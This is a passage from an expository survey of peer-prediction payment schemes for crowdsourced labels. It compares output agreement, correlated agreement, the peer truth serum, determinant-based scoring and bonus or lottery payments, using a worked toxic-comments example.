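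In the toxic-comments example, matching on "toxic" pays 1/0.4 = 2.5 and matching on "not toxic" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25. A worker who finds a comment toxic expects to earn 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 by answering honestly and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 by lying. A worker who finds it not toxic expects 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 by answering honestly and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 by lying. The larger reward for the rarer label removes the incentive to switch to the majority answer, which is what makes output agreement fail.

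This scheme relies on what Radanovic and Faltings call the self-predicting assumption, that people who hold an opinion think it is more common than people who hold any other opinion do. With two labels, this follows from the usual assumptions, but with more labels it may not. For example, on a scale from "harmless" to "severely toxic", people who choose "severely toxic" might see their peers as timid and so expect more "slightly toxic" answers than people who choose "slightly toxic" expect.

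An assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Radanovic and Faltings prove that no scheme based on labels alone can make honesty an equilibrium for all beliefs that satisfy their assumption. They also prove that, with three or more labels, a scheme that adds forecasts still can't cover all beliefs if it scores the label and the forecast separately. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) avoids the extra assumption with a scheme that, according to Cvitanić and colleagues, penalises workers who give the same label but different forecasts. However, the scheme has dishonest equilibria that pay more than honesty.

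### Choice-matching

Choice-matching, the scheme of Cvitanić and colleagues, explicitly links labels to forecasts. A worker's pay is a weighted average of the accuracy of their own forecast and the average accuracy of forecasts by other workers who chose the same label. A worker who expects people with the same opinion to make the same forecast will want to choose the label that matches that opinion, because the worker believes that forecast is right.

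If a worker in the toxic-comments example finds a comment toxic, she believes the right forecast is 40%. By falsely saying "not toxic", she would join a team that forecasts 20%. If the requester uses the quadratic score without the robust serum's rescaling, she would lose (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 points for each of the two labels, or 0.08 in all, from the team's part of her pay. This margin is the same as in the 2005 scheme, but the workers now supply the two forecasts, which the requester previously had to know.

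The scheme pays a worker nothing unless the other workers have between them chosen every available label at least once, so if everyone says "not toxic", nobody gets paid. In a strict equilibrium, any worker who changes strategy alone loses money. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if workers with the same opinion behave alike, every strict equilibrium is either honest or a consistent relabelling, such as everyone swapping "toxic" and "not toxic". The rule can also leave honest workers unpaid in small groups. When ten workers label a mild comment, there is a 39% chance that none of a worker's nine peers says "toxic". With 50 workers, the chance is under 1%.

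Workers with the same opinion can make different forecasts, as long as their forecasts are closer to one another's than to those of people who disagree. This assumption is weaker than Prelec's, but the worker who is hard to offend still violates it. If she expects 60% of her peers to say "toxic", she will prefer the team that forecasts 40% to the one that forecasts 20%. Cvitanić and colleagues note a similar problem in a survey about occupations, where people might claim to be labour economists to share the economists' better forecasts.

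They also show that the shared task doesn't have to be a forecast. A company testing a new product could ask people to rate it and then pick a gift from a list. Each person would receive either their own pick or the pick of someone who gave the same rating. This works if people with the same opinion of the product like the same gifts. An equally natural task for toxicity is hard to think of.

### The cost of forecasts

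Asking for forecasts at least doubles the number of answers each worker gives. With two labels, one percentage is enough, and Witkowski and Parkes suggest disguising it as a score from 0 to 10. With a five-point toxicity scale, workers have to give four numbers per comment. Someone who can judge a comment in a few seconds may well spend longer on the forecast than on the label. The time pressure that already leads workers to skip reading the comments would also apply to the forecasts.

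Comparing workers with a large crowd makes the payments less dependent on luck. In the toxic-comments example with equal weights, a worker who reads the comments scores 0.13 points more on average than one who always says "not toxic" and forecasts 25% for "toxic". If a worker values the effort of reading at 10 cents, a point must be worth at least 77 cents to make reading worthwhile. With enough added to ensure that no honest worker owes money, the requester pays an average of about 76 cents per label, compared with $4.60 when the 2005 scheme uses a single peer. The 76 cents doesn't cover the effort of forecasting, and the requester has to buy many labels for each comment.

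Choice-matching reduces the burden most, because only some of the workers have to make forecasts. The minimum is two more than the number of labels, so four people could forecast for a crowd of 100 who label a comment as toxic or not. The other 96 would only give a label, and their pay would depend on the forecasts of workers who chose the same one. But with so few forecasters, one careless forecast could distort the pay of half the crowd. Forecasts therefore best suit surveys that ask many people a few questions. A requester with thousands of similar comments and a few workers on each would have to collect thousands of forecasts, but could instead use the labels to estimate how opinions are related.

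## Scoring agreement across many tasks

A requester with thousands of comments can measure how often two workers' labels match on the same comment, and how often one worker's label on one comment matches the other's label on a different comment. Matches across different comments happen only through habit or because some labels are common. If the pair match more often on the same comment, the extra matches must come from the comment itself. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, based a payment scheme on this difference for tasks with two possible labels. Workers submit only labels, and the requester doesn't need to know how opinions are distributed.

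To score a worker's label on a comment, the requester does two things:

1. Pick a peer who labelled the same comment, and give the worker a point if the two labels match.
2. Pick a second comment that the worker labelled and a third that the peer labelled, and take away a point if those two labels match.

In the toxic-comments example, honest workers match on 70% of shared comments. On different comments, they match with probability 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. An honest worker therefore earns 0.70 − 0.625 = 0.075 points per label on average. If one worker always answers "not toxic" while the others are honest, that worker matches 75% of the time on both shared and different comments and earns zero on average. If everyone always answers "not toxic", every comparison is a match, and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. A worker who guesses at random also earns zero on average, however often they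 guess "toxic".

The subtraction also removes the pressure on workers with minority opinions. If the requester uses each label once in the first comparison and once in the second, the value of choosing a label is

chance that the peer gives it to this comment − chance that the peer gives it to a random comment.

A worker who finds a comment toxic gets 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for saying so and 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 for saying it isn't. A worker who doesn't find it toxic gets 0.05 for saying so and −0.05 for calling it toxic.

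Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making the effort and reporting honestly is the highest-paying equilibrium, even if some workers are more accurate than others. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, because a worker whose peers ignore the comments earns zero whatever she does, but it now pays less than honesty. If there is even a small chance that someone trustworthy labels each item, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. Their model assumes that each item has a hidden correct answer, which toxicity judgments lack, but Shnayder and colleagues give a simpler proof that needs only a positive correlation between workers' opinions. Workers could still all swap the two labels and earn the same 0.075, but they would have to coordinate for no extra pay.

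If reading takes effort that a worker values at 10 cents, a point must be worth at least $1.33. Adding one point to every score, so that no worker owes money, brings the average cost of an honest label to $1.43, less than a third of the $4.60 that the 2005 scheme costs with a single peer.

### Correlated agreement for three or more labels

Suppose the requester adds a middle label, "rude", and honest workers call 50% of comments harmless, 30% rude and 20% toxic. The table gives invented figures for how often each pair of opinions occurs when two honest workers judge the same comment. The number in brackets is the figure minus what it would be if the two opinions were independent.

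| | Second: harmless | Second: rude | Second: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: harmless | 0.35 (+0.10) | 0.11 (−0.04) | 0.04 (−0.06) |
| First: rude | 0.11 (−0.04) | 0.12 (+0.03) | 0.07 (+0.01) |
| First: toxic | 0.04 (−0.06) | 0.07 (+0.01) | 0.09 (+0.05) |

Shnayder and colleagues call the figures in brackets the delta matrix. If the requester keeps paying only for exact matches, honest workers earn 0.18, the sum of the matrix's diagonal. When one worker finds a comment rude, a peer is slightly more likely than usual to find it toxic, so if all workers call rude comments "toxic", they also collect the two +0.01 entries and earn 0.20.

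Exact matching is safe when a worker who holds one opinion is paired with a peer who is then less likely to hold each of the other opinions. This is plausible for a question like whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but not for a scale. Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 questions from online courses in which students graded one another's work. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

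Their remedy, correlated agreement, treats two labels as matching whenever the delta matrix shows a positive link between them:

1. Replace each positive entry in the delta matrix with 1 and every other entry with 0, to get a score for each pair of labels.
2. Give two workers batches that overlap on at least one item and contain at least three items between them.
3. Choose one or more shared items as bonus items, without telling the workers which, and use the rest as penalty items.
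4. For each bonus item, look up the score for the two workers' labels. Subtract the score for the first worker's label on one penalty item and the second worker's label on a different one.

When there are two labels and workers' opinions are positively correlated, this is the scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh. In general, the average payment is the sum of the delta matrix's entries, each multiplied by the score the workers' reports receive when they hold that pair of opinions. Honest workers score 1 exactly where the entry is positive, so their average payment is the sum of the positive entries. No strategy can earn more, because every score is 0 or 1. A worker who ignores the items gives the same report whatever her opinion would have been, so all the entries for a given opinion of the other worker receive the same score. Her average payment is zero, because every row and column of the matrix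 adds up to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. It means that no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest, and that any combination in which someone ignores the items pays strictly less. A worker who forms an opinion and misreports it can still earn as much as an honest one. In the three-label example, "rude" and "toxic" have identical scores against every other label, so a worker can call all rude comments "toxic" without losing any pay. About half of the course questions had interchangeable grades like these. Shnayder and colleagues argue that someone who has already formed an opinion has no reason to misstate it if lying pays no better. That is reasonable for a bored worker, but not for one who has a motive other than pay.

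The guarantee also depends on what the other workers do. If all the peers in the two-label example swapped their labels, an honest worker would earn −0.075 and would earn more by swapping hers too.

The requester needs to know only the signs in the delta matrix. For two toxicity labels, the requester need only assume that one worker's reaction makes the same reaction more likely in another. For longer scales, the requester can split the items into two halves and use the reports on each half to estimate the signs for scoring the other. Workers could distort the estimate by misreporting, but the signs that honest reports produce allow the highest pay. With estimated signs, the guarantee holds only approximately, and the number of items needed for a given precision grows with the cube of the number of labels.

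### The peer truth serum

Like Radanovic and Faltings's scheme with forecasts, the peer truth serum pays more for matching on a rare label, but it doesn't require forecasts. It pays 1/*R*(*x*) when a worker and a peer both give label *x*, and nothing when their labels differ. In the version in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016), *R*(*x*) is the share of label *x* among all reports except the worker's own.

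In the toxic-comments example, a match on "toxic" pays 1/0.25 = 4 and a match on "not toxic" pays 1/0.75 = 1.33. Workers can expect these payments:

| Opinion | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Finds it toxic | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.8 |
| Doesn't find it toxic | 0.8 × 1.33 = 1.07 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

Earlier versions of the serum used a fixed *R* that the requester knew in advance, so workers could all answer "toxic" and collect 4 each time. When *R* comes from the workers' own reports, it rises to 1 if everyone gives the same label, so a match pays only 1. A worker who ignores the comments also averages 1, whatever label she picks. Radanovic and colleagues subtract this 1 from the score so that answering without effort earns nothing on average.

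Without the subtraction, honest workers score 1.2 on average, 0.2 more than workers who don't read. To cover 10 cents of effort, the requester has to pay 50 cents per point, so an honest label costs 60 cents on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme costs more because the requester has to offset negative scores, which the serum never produces.

The scheme requires the self-predicting condition. Write *P*(*y*) for the share of peers who a worker expects to hold opinion *y* before seeing the item, and *P*(*y* | *x*) for the share after forming opinion *x*. The condition is

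*P*(*x* | *x*) / *P*(*x*) > *P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*) for every other label *y*.

Holding an opinion must raise a worker's estimate of that opinion's popularity by a larger proportion than it raises her estimate of any other opinion's popularity. If workers are interchangeable, the scheme with forecasts needs the same assumption. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption is weaker than the one output agreement requires, because a worker doesn't have to expect to be in the majority. Workers can also start with different beliefs about how common each opinion is.

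In the three-label example, a worker who finds a comment rude raises her estimate for "rude" from 30% to 40%, a factor of 1.33. She also raises her estimate for "toxic" from 20% to 23%, but that is a factor of only 1.17, so she does best to say "rude". The next table compares average scores when everyone is honest with average scores when everyone calls rude comments "toxic". The schemes use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

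| Scheme | Everyone honest | Everyone calls rude comments "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, minus matches on different items | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Peer truth serum, after subtracting 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The serum's advantage here is fragile. If the first worker called a comment rude and the second called it toxic 8% of the time instead of 7%, the reverse happened equally often, and matches on each of these labels fell by one percentage point, the factors would be 1.22 for "rude" and 1.33 for "toxic". Workers who found a comment rude would then gain by calling it toxic. Correlated agreement would still give them no reason to lie.

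The serum also needs enough items to estimate how common each label is. With only two items, it is equivalent to Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and has the same weakness with related labels. By the formula of Radanovic and colleagues, ten comments are enough to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium in the three-label example. About 30 would be needed if the rarest label made up only 5% of reports and the labels were just as closely related.

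Honest workers can earn more than guessers even if most workers are careless. Suppose that in the two-label example only a tenth of workers read the comments, and the rest label a quarter of them "toxic" at random. A worker who finds a comment toxic would still expect to earn 1.06 by saying so, compared with 1 by guessing. But reading would earn only a tenth of what it does among honest workers, so the requester would have to multiply the payments by ten.

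### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a general reason why such schemes work. They propose paying each worker the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, a measure of how much information one worker's reports give about the other's. The measure must be zero when the reports are independent, and it must obey the data processing inequality, which means that changing one set of reports without looking at the other can never increase it. A worker who lies, guesses or merges two labels is changing her honest reports in this way, so she cannot increase the measure. They show that the 2005 peer-prediction scheme, the Bayesian truth serum and Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme all fit this framework.

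The standard measure is Shannon's, which adds up, over all pairs of labels,

probability of the pair × ln(probability of the pair / probability if independent).

Shannon's measure is 0.019 for two honest workers in the toxic-comments example. If one of them flips a random 10% of her labels, it falls to 0.011. But a requester sees only a limited number of labels, and because the measure uses a logarithm, no payment calculated from those labels can have an average exactly equal to it. A scheme that pays an estimate therefore keeps the guarantee only approximately.

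Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids the problem by using a determinant, which involves only multiplication, addition and subtraction. For two labels, the determinant of the table of opinions is

(both toxic × neither toxic) − (only first toxic × only second toxic),

or 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0375. If the opinions were independent, the two products would be equal and the determinant would be zero. The scheme has three steps:

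1. Give two workers the same items and divide the items into two groups.
2. For each group, make a table that counts how often the workers gave each pair of labels.
3. Calculate the determinant of each table, multiply the two determinants, and pay the worker in proportion to the result.

Four comments are split into two groups of two. If each worker calls exactly one comment in a group toxic, the group scores 1 when they choose the same comment and −1 when they choose different ones. Otherwise, it scores 0. Over many batches, the average product of the two group scores is proportional to the square of the determinant of the matrix of joint report probabilities.

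Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it pays at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other workers do. A worker's strategy can be written as a table of the probability of each report given each opinion. The determinant of a product of tables is the product of their determinants, so

determinant of the reports = worker's strategy × opinions × peer's strategy,

where each term on the right stands for a determinant. The worker controls only the first. Its size can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if she is honest or consistently swaps labels. Someone who flips 10% of her labels has a strategy with determinant 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. This cuts the determinant of the reports from 0.0375 to 0.030 and her average pay by 36%, because the pay depends on the square. Always giving the same label makes both the determinant and the pay zero. In the three-label example, calling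 all rude comments "toxic" also makes the determinant zero, so unlike correlated agreement this scheme punishes it.

Squaring removes the sign, so a worker still does best by being honest even if their peer has opposite tastes or swaps the labels. But this dominance covers only what workers report, not whether they make an effort. If the peer always gives the same label, an honest worker earns zero and has no reason to read the items. As Kong acknowledges, no such scheme can motivate effort when nobody else makes any.

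Each group must contain at least as many items as there are labels, so the scheme needs at least four items for two labels and ten for a five-point scale. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two labels, no payment of this kind works with three or fewer items, and only the squared determinant and its multiples work with four or five. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that, in general, the minimum is twice the number of labels. These minimums are enough to make honesty pay best on average, but they don't make individual payments reliable. With four comments, the determinant scheme pays zero in more than 97% of batches.

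With three or more labels, the determinant can also be zero even though workers' opinions are related, and then a worker earns nothing by reading the items. This happens, for example, when workers who hold one opinion have beliefs about their peers exactly halfway between the beliefs of workers who hold the other two. Kong proves that if one worker rates with five stars and the other with only thumbs up or down, any scheme of this kind with a fixed number of items must pay the five-star worker zero on average. Aznag and colleagues avoid the first problem by letting the number of items vary at random. Their measure, based on the quadratic score, rewards every distinction that affects a worker's beliefs about her peer, and it needs fewer than three items on average.

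### Items that don't look alike

All the schemes so far rely on the items being interchangeable until someone judges them. Comments can be mild or contested, but workers must not be able to sort them by a method easier than judging them. If they can, comparing labels on different items no longer measures how much workers could agree without reading the comments.

Suppose again that a quarter of comments contain swear words and all workers label exactly those comments "toxic". They always match on shared comments and match 62.5% of the time on different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme they earn 0.375, five times as much as honest workers. The peer truth serum also pays them five times as much, after subtracting 1 from each average payment, and the determinant scheme pays 25 times as much. Radanovic and colleagues warn about features like swear words and advise using batches of items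 that are very similar on the surface. If a requester put all comments with swear words in a separate batch, workers who called everything in it "toxic" would earn nothing. But requesters can't sort by every feature that workers might notice, such as length, topic or the name of a politician.

A requester can use the items' features in the scoring instead of sorting the items. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, train a classifier on the other workers' labels and use its prediction in place of a peer's report. The classifier can learn that insults about appearance usually get a different label from complaints about the weather, so the items don't have to be alike. Most items need only one label, because a worker doesn't need a human peer on the same item. To keep a worker's own label out of the prediction, the requester can divide the workers into two groups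 and score each with a classifier trained on the other.

The method assumes that every item has a true label, which workers sometimes get wrong. In the toxic-comments example, the hidden kind of comment can play this part. Counting "contested" as the true label that corresponds to a "toxic" report, workers miss 50% of contested comments and wrongly flag 10% of mild ones. The requester doesn't know these error rates, but can work them out from two observations and one known quantity:

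- Workers who label the same comment agree 70% of the time, which the requester learns by assigning some comments twice.
- Workers call 25% of comments toxic.
- The requester knows that 37.5% of comments are contested.

The resulting equations have two solutions. One gives error rates of 50% and 10%, and the other gives 100% and 40%. Liu and Chen assume that honest workers' two error rates add up to less than 100%, which leaves only the first. The requester uses the rates to correct both the training of the classifier and the payments. In a simple version, the scores are:

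| Report | Classifier predicts "contested" | Classifier predicts "mild" |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" | 1.25 | −2.25 |
| "Not toxic" | −1.25 | 0.25 |

If the classifier is always right, a worker who finds a comment toxic expects to score 0.38 by answering honestly and −0.88 by lying, because she thinks the comment is 75% likely to be contested. A worker who doesn't find it toxic expects −0.13 by answering honestly and −1.38 by lying. Honest workers average zero, and a worker who always answers "not toxic" averages −0.31.

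Liu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the classifier can learn to do better than guessing. They also show how to prevent equilibria in which everyone reports uninformatively or everyone swaps the labels, which the schemes described earlier can't do. To do this, the requester must know how common each true label is. For a question like whether a website contains adult content, a requester might estimate this from an expert sample. For toxicity, the requester would need to know how many comments are contested, which is close to what they are collecting the labels to learn. A classifier also doesn't protect against workers who label comments by whether they contain swear words, because it would learn the same rule.

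### One strategy for every item

Another shared assumption is that each worker uses one rule for all items, such as always reporting honestly or flipping 10% of labels. This assumption is only slightly restrictive for the schemes of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. If each worker sees the items in a separate random order, a worker who uses different rules for different items earns the same on average as one who mixes those rules at random.

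The determinant scheme depends more heavily on the assumption. In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) considers workers who see the whole batch before reporting, as many crowd workers can. They might decide in advance how many comments to call toxic, perhaps to avoid seeming too harsh. Frongillo proves that honesty is still a best response if a worker's peers treat each item separately, so honest reporting by everyone remains an equilibrium. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and the honest equilibrium is not always the best paid. In his example, two workers always share the same opinion, which is equally likely to be high or low. If both report honestly on four items, each earns 1/4 on average. If both ignore the items and report high, low, high, low, each earns 1 every time.

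Showing each worker the items in a separate random order defeats that pattern, because the two workers' labels then match only by chance. But workers can restore a common order if the items differ visibly. If both label the two longest of four comments "toxic", and the requester pairs the comments at random, they earn 2/3 on average, compared with less than 0.006 for honest workers in the toxic-comments example.

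The schemes also assume that a worker has no more possible opinions than there are labels. But offensiveness is a matter of degree, and each worker has to decide where "toxic" begins. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies workers who have such a cutoff and finds that most equilibria of several well-known two-label schemes disappear. Suppose a comment falls just short of a worker's cutoff, and she thinks a peer is 30% likely to call it toxic. That is above the overall rate of 25%, so the peer truth serum pays her an average of 1.2 for saying "toxic" and 0.93 for the honest answer, "not toxic". Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme also favours "toxic". If everyone responds this way, the cutoff moves and the labels no longer mean what the requester asked for. Frongillo and colleagues propose a scheme that keeps a wider range of cutoffs stable, which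 gives the requester more control over where workers draw the line.

All these results assume that workers care only about their average pay and their effort, which *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists as a standard assumption in this literature. The worker who is hard to offend also still has a reason to lie. If she expects half her peers to say "toxic", the peer truth serum pays her 2 for saying it too and 0.67 for answering honestly.

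## Turning scores into payments

The schemes that compare labels across many tasks pay an honest worker more on average than a careless one, as long as the worker's peers are honest. But each worker labels a limited number of comments, so her score depends partly on luck. Requesters may also give a bonus to high scorers or dismiss low scorers instead of paying in proportion to scores. The reports that earn the best average score may then not be the ones most likely to win the bonus or keep the job.

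### How many comments a score needs

Under correlated agreement, the requester could sort the comments in the toxic-comments example into pairs. A worker gains a point if her label on one comment matches a peer's label on that comment, and loses a point if it matches the peer's label on the other comment in the pair. An honest worker scores 1 on 22.5% of pairs, −1 on 15% and 0 on the rest. Her average score is 0.075, but the standard deviation is 0.61, about eight times as large.

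A worker who guesses scores zero on average. An honest worker's expected average is higher, but after 20 pairs she still has more than a one-in-three chance of a total score of zero or less. Her expected average is two standard errors above zero only after about 260 pairs, or 520 comments. The requester can reduce the noise by comparing each label with the peer's labels on all the other comments, which lowers the number of comments needed to about 120.

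Aznag and colleagues prove a minimum of four comments for two labels, which is enough only to make honesty pay best on average. With *k* comments, the average payment is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the probabilities of each pair of labels. It must be zero when the two workers' labels are unrelated, and it can never be negative. Any polynomial that meets both conditions is a multiple of the squared determinant, which has degree four, so with three comments the average payment can only be zero. Six comments allow other measures, such as one that pays slightly more when workers use one label much more often than the other.

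Aznag and colleagues also find the least noisy way to pay the determinant score. With four comments, it pays nothing unless each worker calls exactly two of them toxic. The worker then earns 8/3 if the two workers agree on all four comments or on none, and loses 4/3 if they agree on two. In the toxic-comments example, honest workers get zero in 94% of batches, and they lose (3.2%) more often than they win (2.5%). Their average payment would be two standard errors above zero only after about 1,800 batches, or more than 7,000 comments. Scoring all the comments as one large batch reduces this to roughly 500 comments.

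A requester can lower the number of comments without making the scores more reliable, for example by scoring a random tenth of the batches and paying ten times as much for each. The fastest scheme in the paper, which needs fewer than three comments on average, also has a loophole. If a worker calls the first two comments toxic and her peer gives both the same label, she keeps labelling until she says "toxic" again, and her pay rises with each extra comment. She can therefore raise her pay for as long as she keeps answering "not toxic". Aznag and colleagues point this out and offer a slower version in which the number of comments doesn't affect the pay.

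### Bonuses for high scores

Under the peer truth serum, a bonus for top scores can make lying more profitable than honesty. In the toxic-comments example, an honest worker scores an average of 1.2 per comment, and one who always says "toxic" averages 1.0. But the honest worker gets the top score, 4 for a match on "toxic", on only 10% of comments, while the worker who always says "toxic" gets it on 25%. If the requester pays a bonus only for a score of 4, the dishonest worker earns two and a half times as much on average.

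Averaging over more comments helps only if the pass mark is low. The table shows each worker's chance of reaching various average scores over 20 comments.

| Pass mark | Honest worker | Always says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 53% | 38% |
| 1.6 | 8% | 10% |
| 1.8 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Always saying "toxic" lowers workers' average score but makes their scores more variable, and the extra variation helps a worker who needs an unusually high score.

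Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement than a truthful equilibrium, based on stochastic dominance. If the peer is honest, an honest worker must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Any worker who prefers a higher score to a lower one then does best by being honest, whether her pay is proportional to her score, she gets a bonus for scoring above a threshold, or she loses her job for scoring below one.

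Output agreement meets this requirement when workers on each side expect to be in the majority, because each comment has only two outcomes, a match or no match. Correlated agreement can fail to meet it when the requester reuses comments to reduce noise. Suppose each of two comments serves once as the shared comment and once as the comparison. An honest worker in the toxic-comments example has a 4.5% chance of the lowest possible score. A worker who gives both comments the same label always scores zero, so she would be safer than the honest worker if the requester dismissed the lowest scorers.

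With two labels, using each comment in only one pair solves the problem. A worker who always gives the same label then scores 1 on 18.75% of pairs and −1 on another 18.75%, so the honest worker gets more high scores and fewer low ones. However, the scores are noisier, which raises the number of comments needed from about 120 to 520. With three or more labels, using each comment only once doesn't always work.

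### Lotteries

A requester can make any truthful scheme with bounded scores meet the requirement by using the score to set the worker's chance of winning a fixed prize. Under the peer truth serum, a match on "toxic" would always win the prize, a match on "not toxic" would win one time in three, and a mismatch would never win. An honest worker then wins on 30% of comments, and a worker who always says "toxic" wins on 25%. Because the only outcomes are winning and losing, the report with the highest average score is also the most likely to win.

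Holding one lottery for a whole batch wastes most of the information in it. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity called sensitivity:

change in the expected score per unit of effort / standard deviation of the score.

Effort here is the share of comments that the worker reads instead of guessing. A sensitivity of 1.6 means that skipping a tenth of the comments lowers the expected score by about 0.16 standard deviations. For output agreement on *n* comments, a single lottery divides the sensitivity by √*n*, or by 10 for 100 comments.

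A more sensitive method divides the comments into groups, holds a separate lottery for each, and uses the share of lotteries won as the score. With *K* groups, its sensitivity is √*K* times that of a single lottery. The peer truth serum can treat each comment as its own group, while correlated agreement needs two comments per group.

### Enforced agreement

Zhang and colleagues also propose a scheme for two labels that needs no lottery. Enforced agreement has three steps:

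1. The requester decides how many comments should count as toxic, say 25 out of 100.
2. If a worker calls more than 25 toxic, the requester changes randomly chosen "toxic" labels to "not toxic" until 25 are left. If she calls fewer than 25 toxic, the requester changes labels in the other direction.
3. The worker earns a point for each label that now matches a peer's.

Overusing the common label no longer helps, because the requester corrects the totals. The worker can only influence which comments get which label. If she swaps the labels of a comment she finds toxic and one she doesn't, the chance that her "not toxic" label matches falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance that her "toxic" label matches falls from 0.4 to 0.2. She therefore becomes less likely to reach any given score. The proof works for any quota and requires only that workers' opinions be positively correlated.

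Enforced agreement does not remove the uninformative equilibrium. If everyone always says "not toxic", each worker still matches on 75% of comments after the requester's changes, compared with about 69% for honest workers. Enforced agreement also works poorly for scales with more than two labels. With three labels, stochastic dominance requires that people who find a comment harmless and people who find it rude expect the same share of "toxic" labels from their peers, which is implausible.

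The next table gives the sensitivity of each scheme in the toxic-comments example, for a worker who reads all of 100 comments.

| Scheme | Sensitivity | Meets the dominance requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer truth serum | 1.8 | No |
| Correlated agreement, reusing comments | 1.8 | No |
| Output agreement | 1.6 | No |
| Enforced agreement, quota of 25 toxic | 1.6 | Yes |
| Enforced agreement, quota of 50 toxic | 1.2 | Yes |
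| Peer truth serum, one lottery per comment | 1.1 | Yes |
| Correlated agreement, separate pairs | 0.9 | Yes |
| Correlated agreement, separate pairs with lotteries | 0.5 | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues found much the same order in simulations based on two real datasets. With two labels, enforced agreement was the most sensitive scheme that met the requirement, except when each label's share was within about three percentage points of 50%. In that range, the peer truth serum with lotteries was more sensitive. It was also the best scheme that met the requirement in a dataset of tweets with four sentiment labels.

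They also simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 items and received a bonus if their score fell in the top quarter. Enforced agreement with this bonus elicited a given level of effort for less money than the cheapest scheme with proportional pay, and its advantage grew with the level of effort. The bonus figures leave out the requirement that pay at least cover the worker's effort, so the real saving could be smaller.

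### Whether scores reflect the quality of the work

Even if careful work pays on average, that doesn't help a careful worker who gets a low score. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) point out that, for students who grade each other's work, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They define measurement integrity as the extent to which a scheme's payments measure the quality of each person's reports.

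Burrell and Schoenebeck tested the payment scheme on simulated classes of 500 students, who each graded four pieces of work per assignment. The students graded honestly but differed in effort and in how generous they were. Burrell and Schoenebeck compared each student's payment with the squared error of her grades. They then repeated the comparison with four semesters of real grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

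In the simulations, a simple rule that pays students for staying close to the average grade produced payments almost perfectly correlated with accuracy once there were enough assignments. All but two of the peer-prediction schemes did worse than even output agreement, and those two used a statistical model of graders' biases and reliability. The real grades gave noisier results but broadly the same ranking. The researchers left Kong's determinant scheme out of the main comparison because, without major changes, it would have paid every student zero.

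The simple rule is also easy to game. A student who moved all her grades towards the usual average rose in the ranking, whether or not others did the same. Under one of the two model-based schemes, none of the dishonest strategies in the simulations gave a student a meaningful average gain. Such a model requires past data on how people grade, as the 2005 peer-prediction scheme requires past data on how opinions are related.

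These results only partly apply to toxicity labels. The course had final grades to measure accuracy against, but a contested comment has no correct label. A rule that pays workers for being close to the average would give high scores to people with typical opinions and low scores to careful readers with unusual ones. Sensitivity avoids this problem because it measures how scores respond to effort, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a one-to-one correspondence between sensitivity and measurement integrity. But sensitivity describes how one worker's score changes when she reads more, so it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between workers with different opinions.

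### Paying by rank

Proportional pay can be very expensive. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, give an example in which full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. To make the last dollar of effort worthwhile, the requester must pay $10 per point. Scores can fall to zero, so if no worker may owe money, the requester pays an average of $100 for $10 of effort. Subtracting 9 from every score would cut the average payment to $10, but unlucky workers would then owe money.

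Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest paying workers according to their rank instead. If scores are normally distributed and workers don't mind risk, the cheapest way to motivate them is often a single prize for the top scorer. But the prize may be too small to make the job worth taking. If an $80 prize induces ten workers to put in $10 of effort each, they receive only $8 each on average. Raising the prize would change how hard they work, so the requester should share the money equally among a larger group of top scorers. In simulations with 52 workers and 1,000 tasks, paying by rank cost much less than proportional pay for almost every level of effort.

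A single prize for the top scorer rewards variable scores even more than a high pass mark does. Suppose 50 workers each label 20 comments under the peer truth serum, and all of a worker's rivals are honest. The worker has a 2% chance of winning by answering honestly and about a 3% chance by always saying "toxic".

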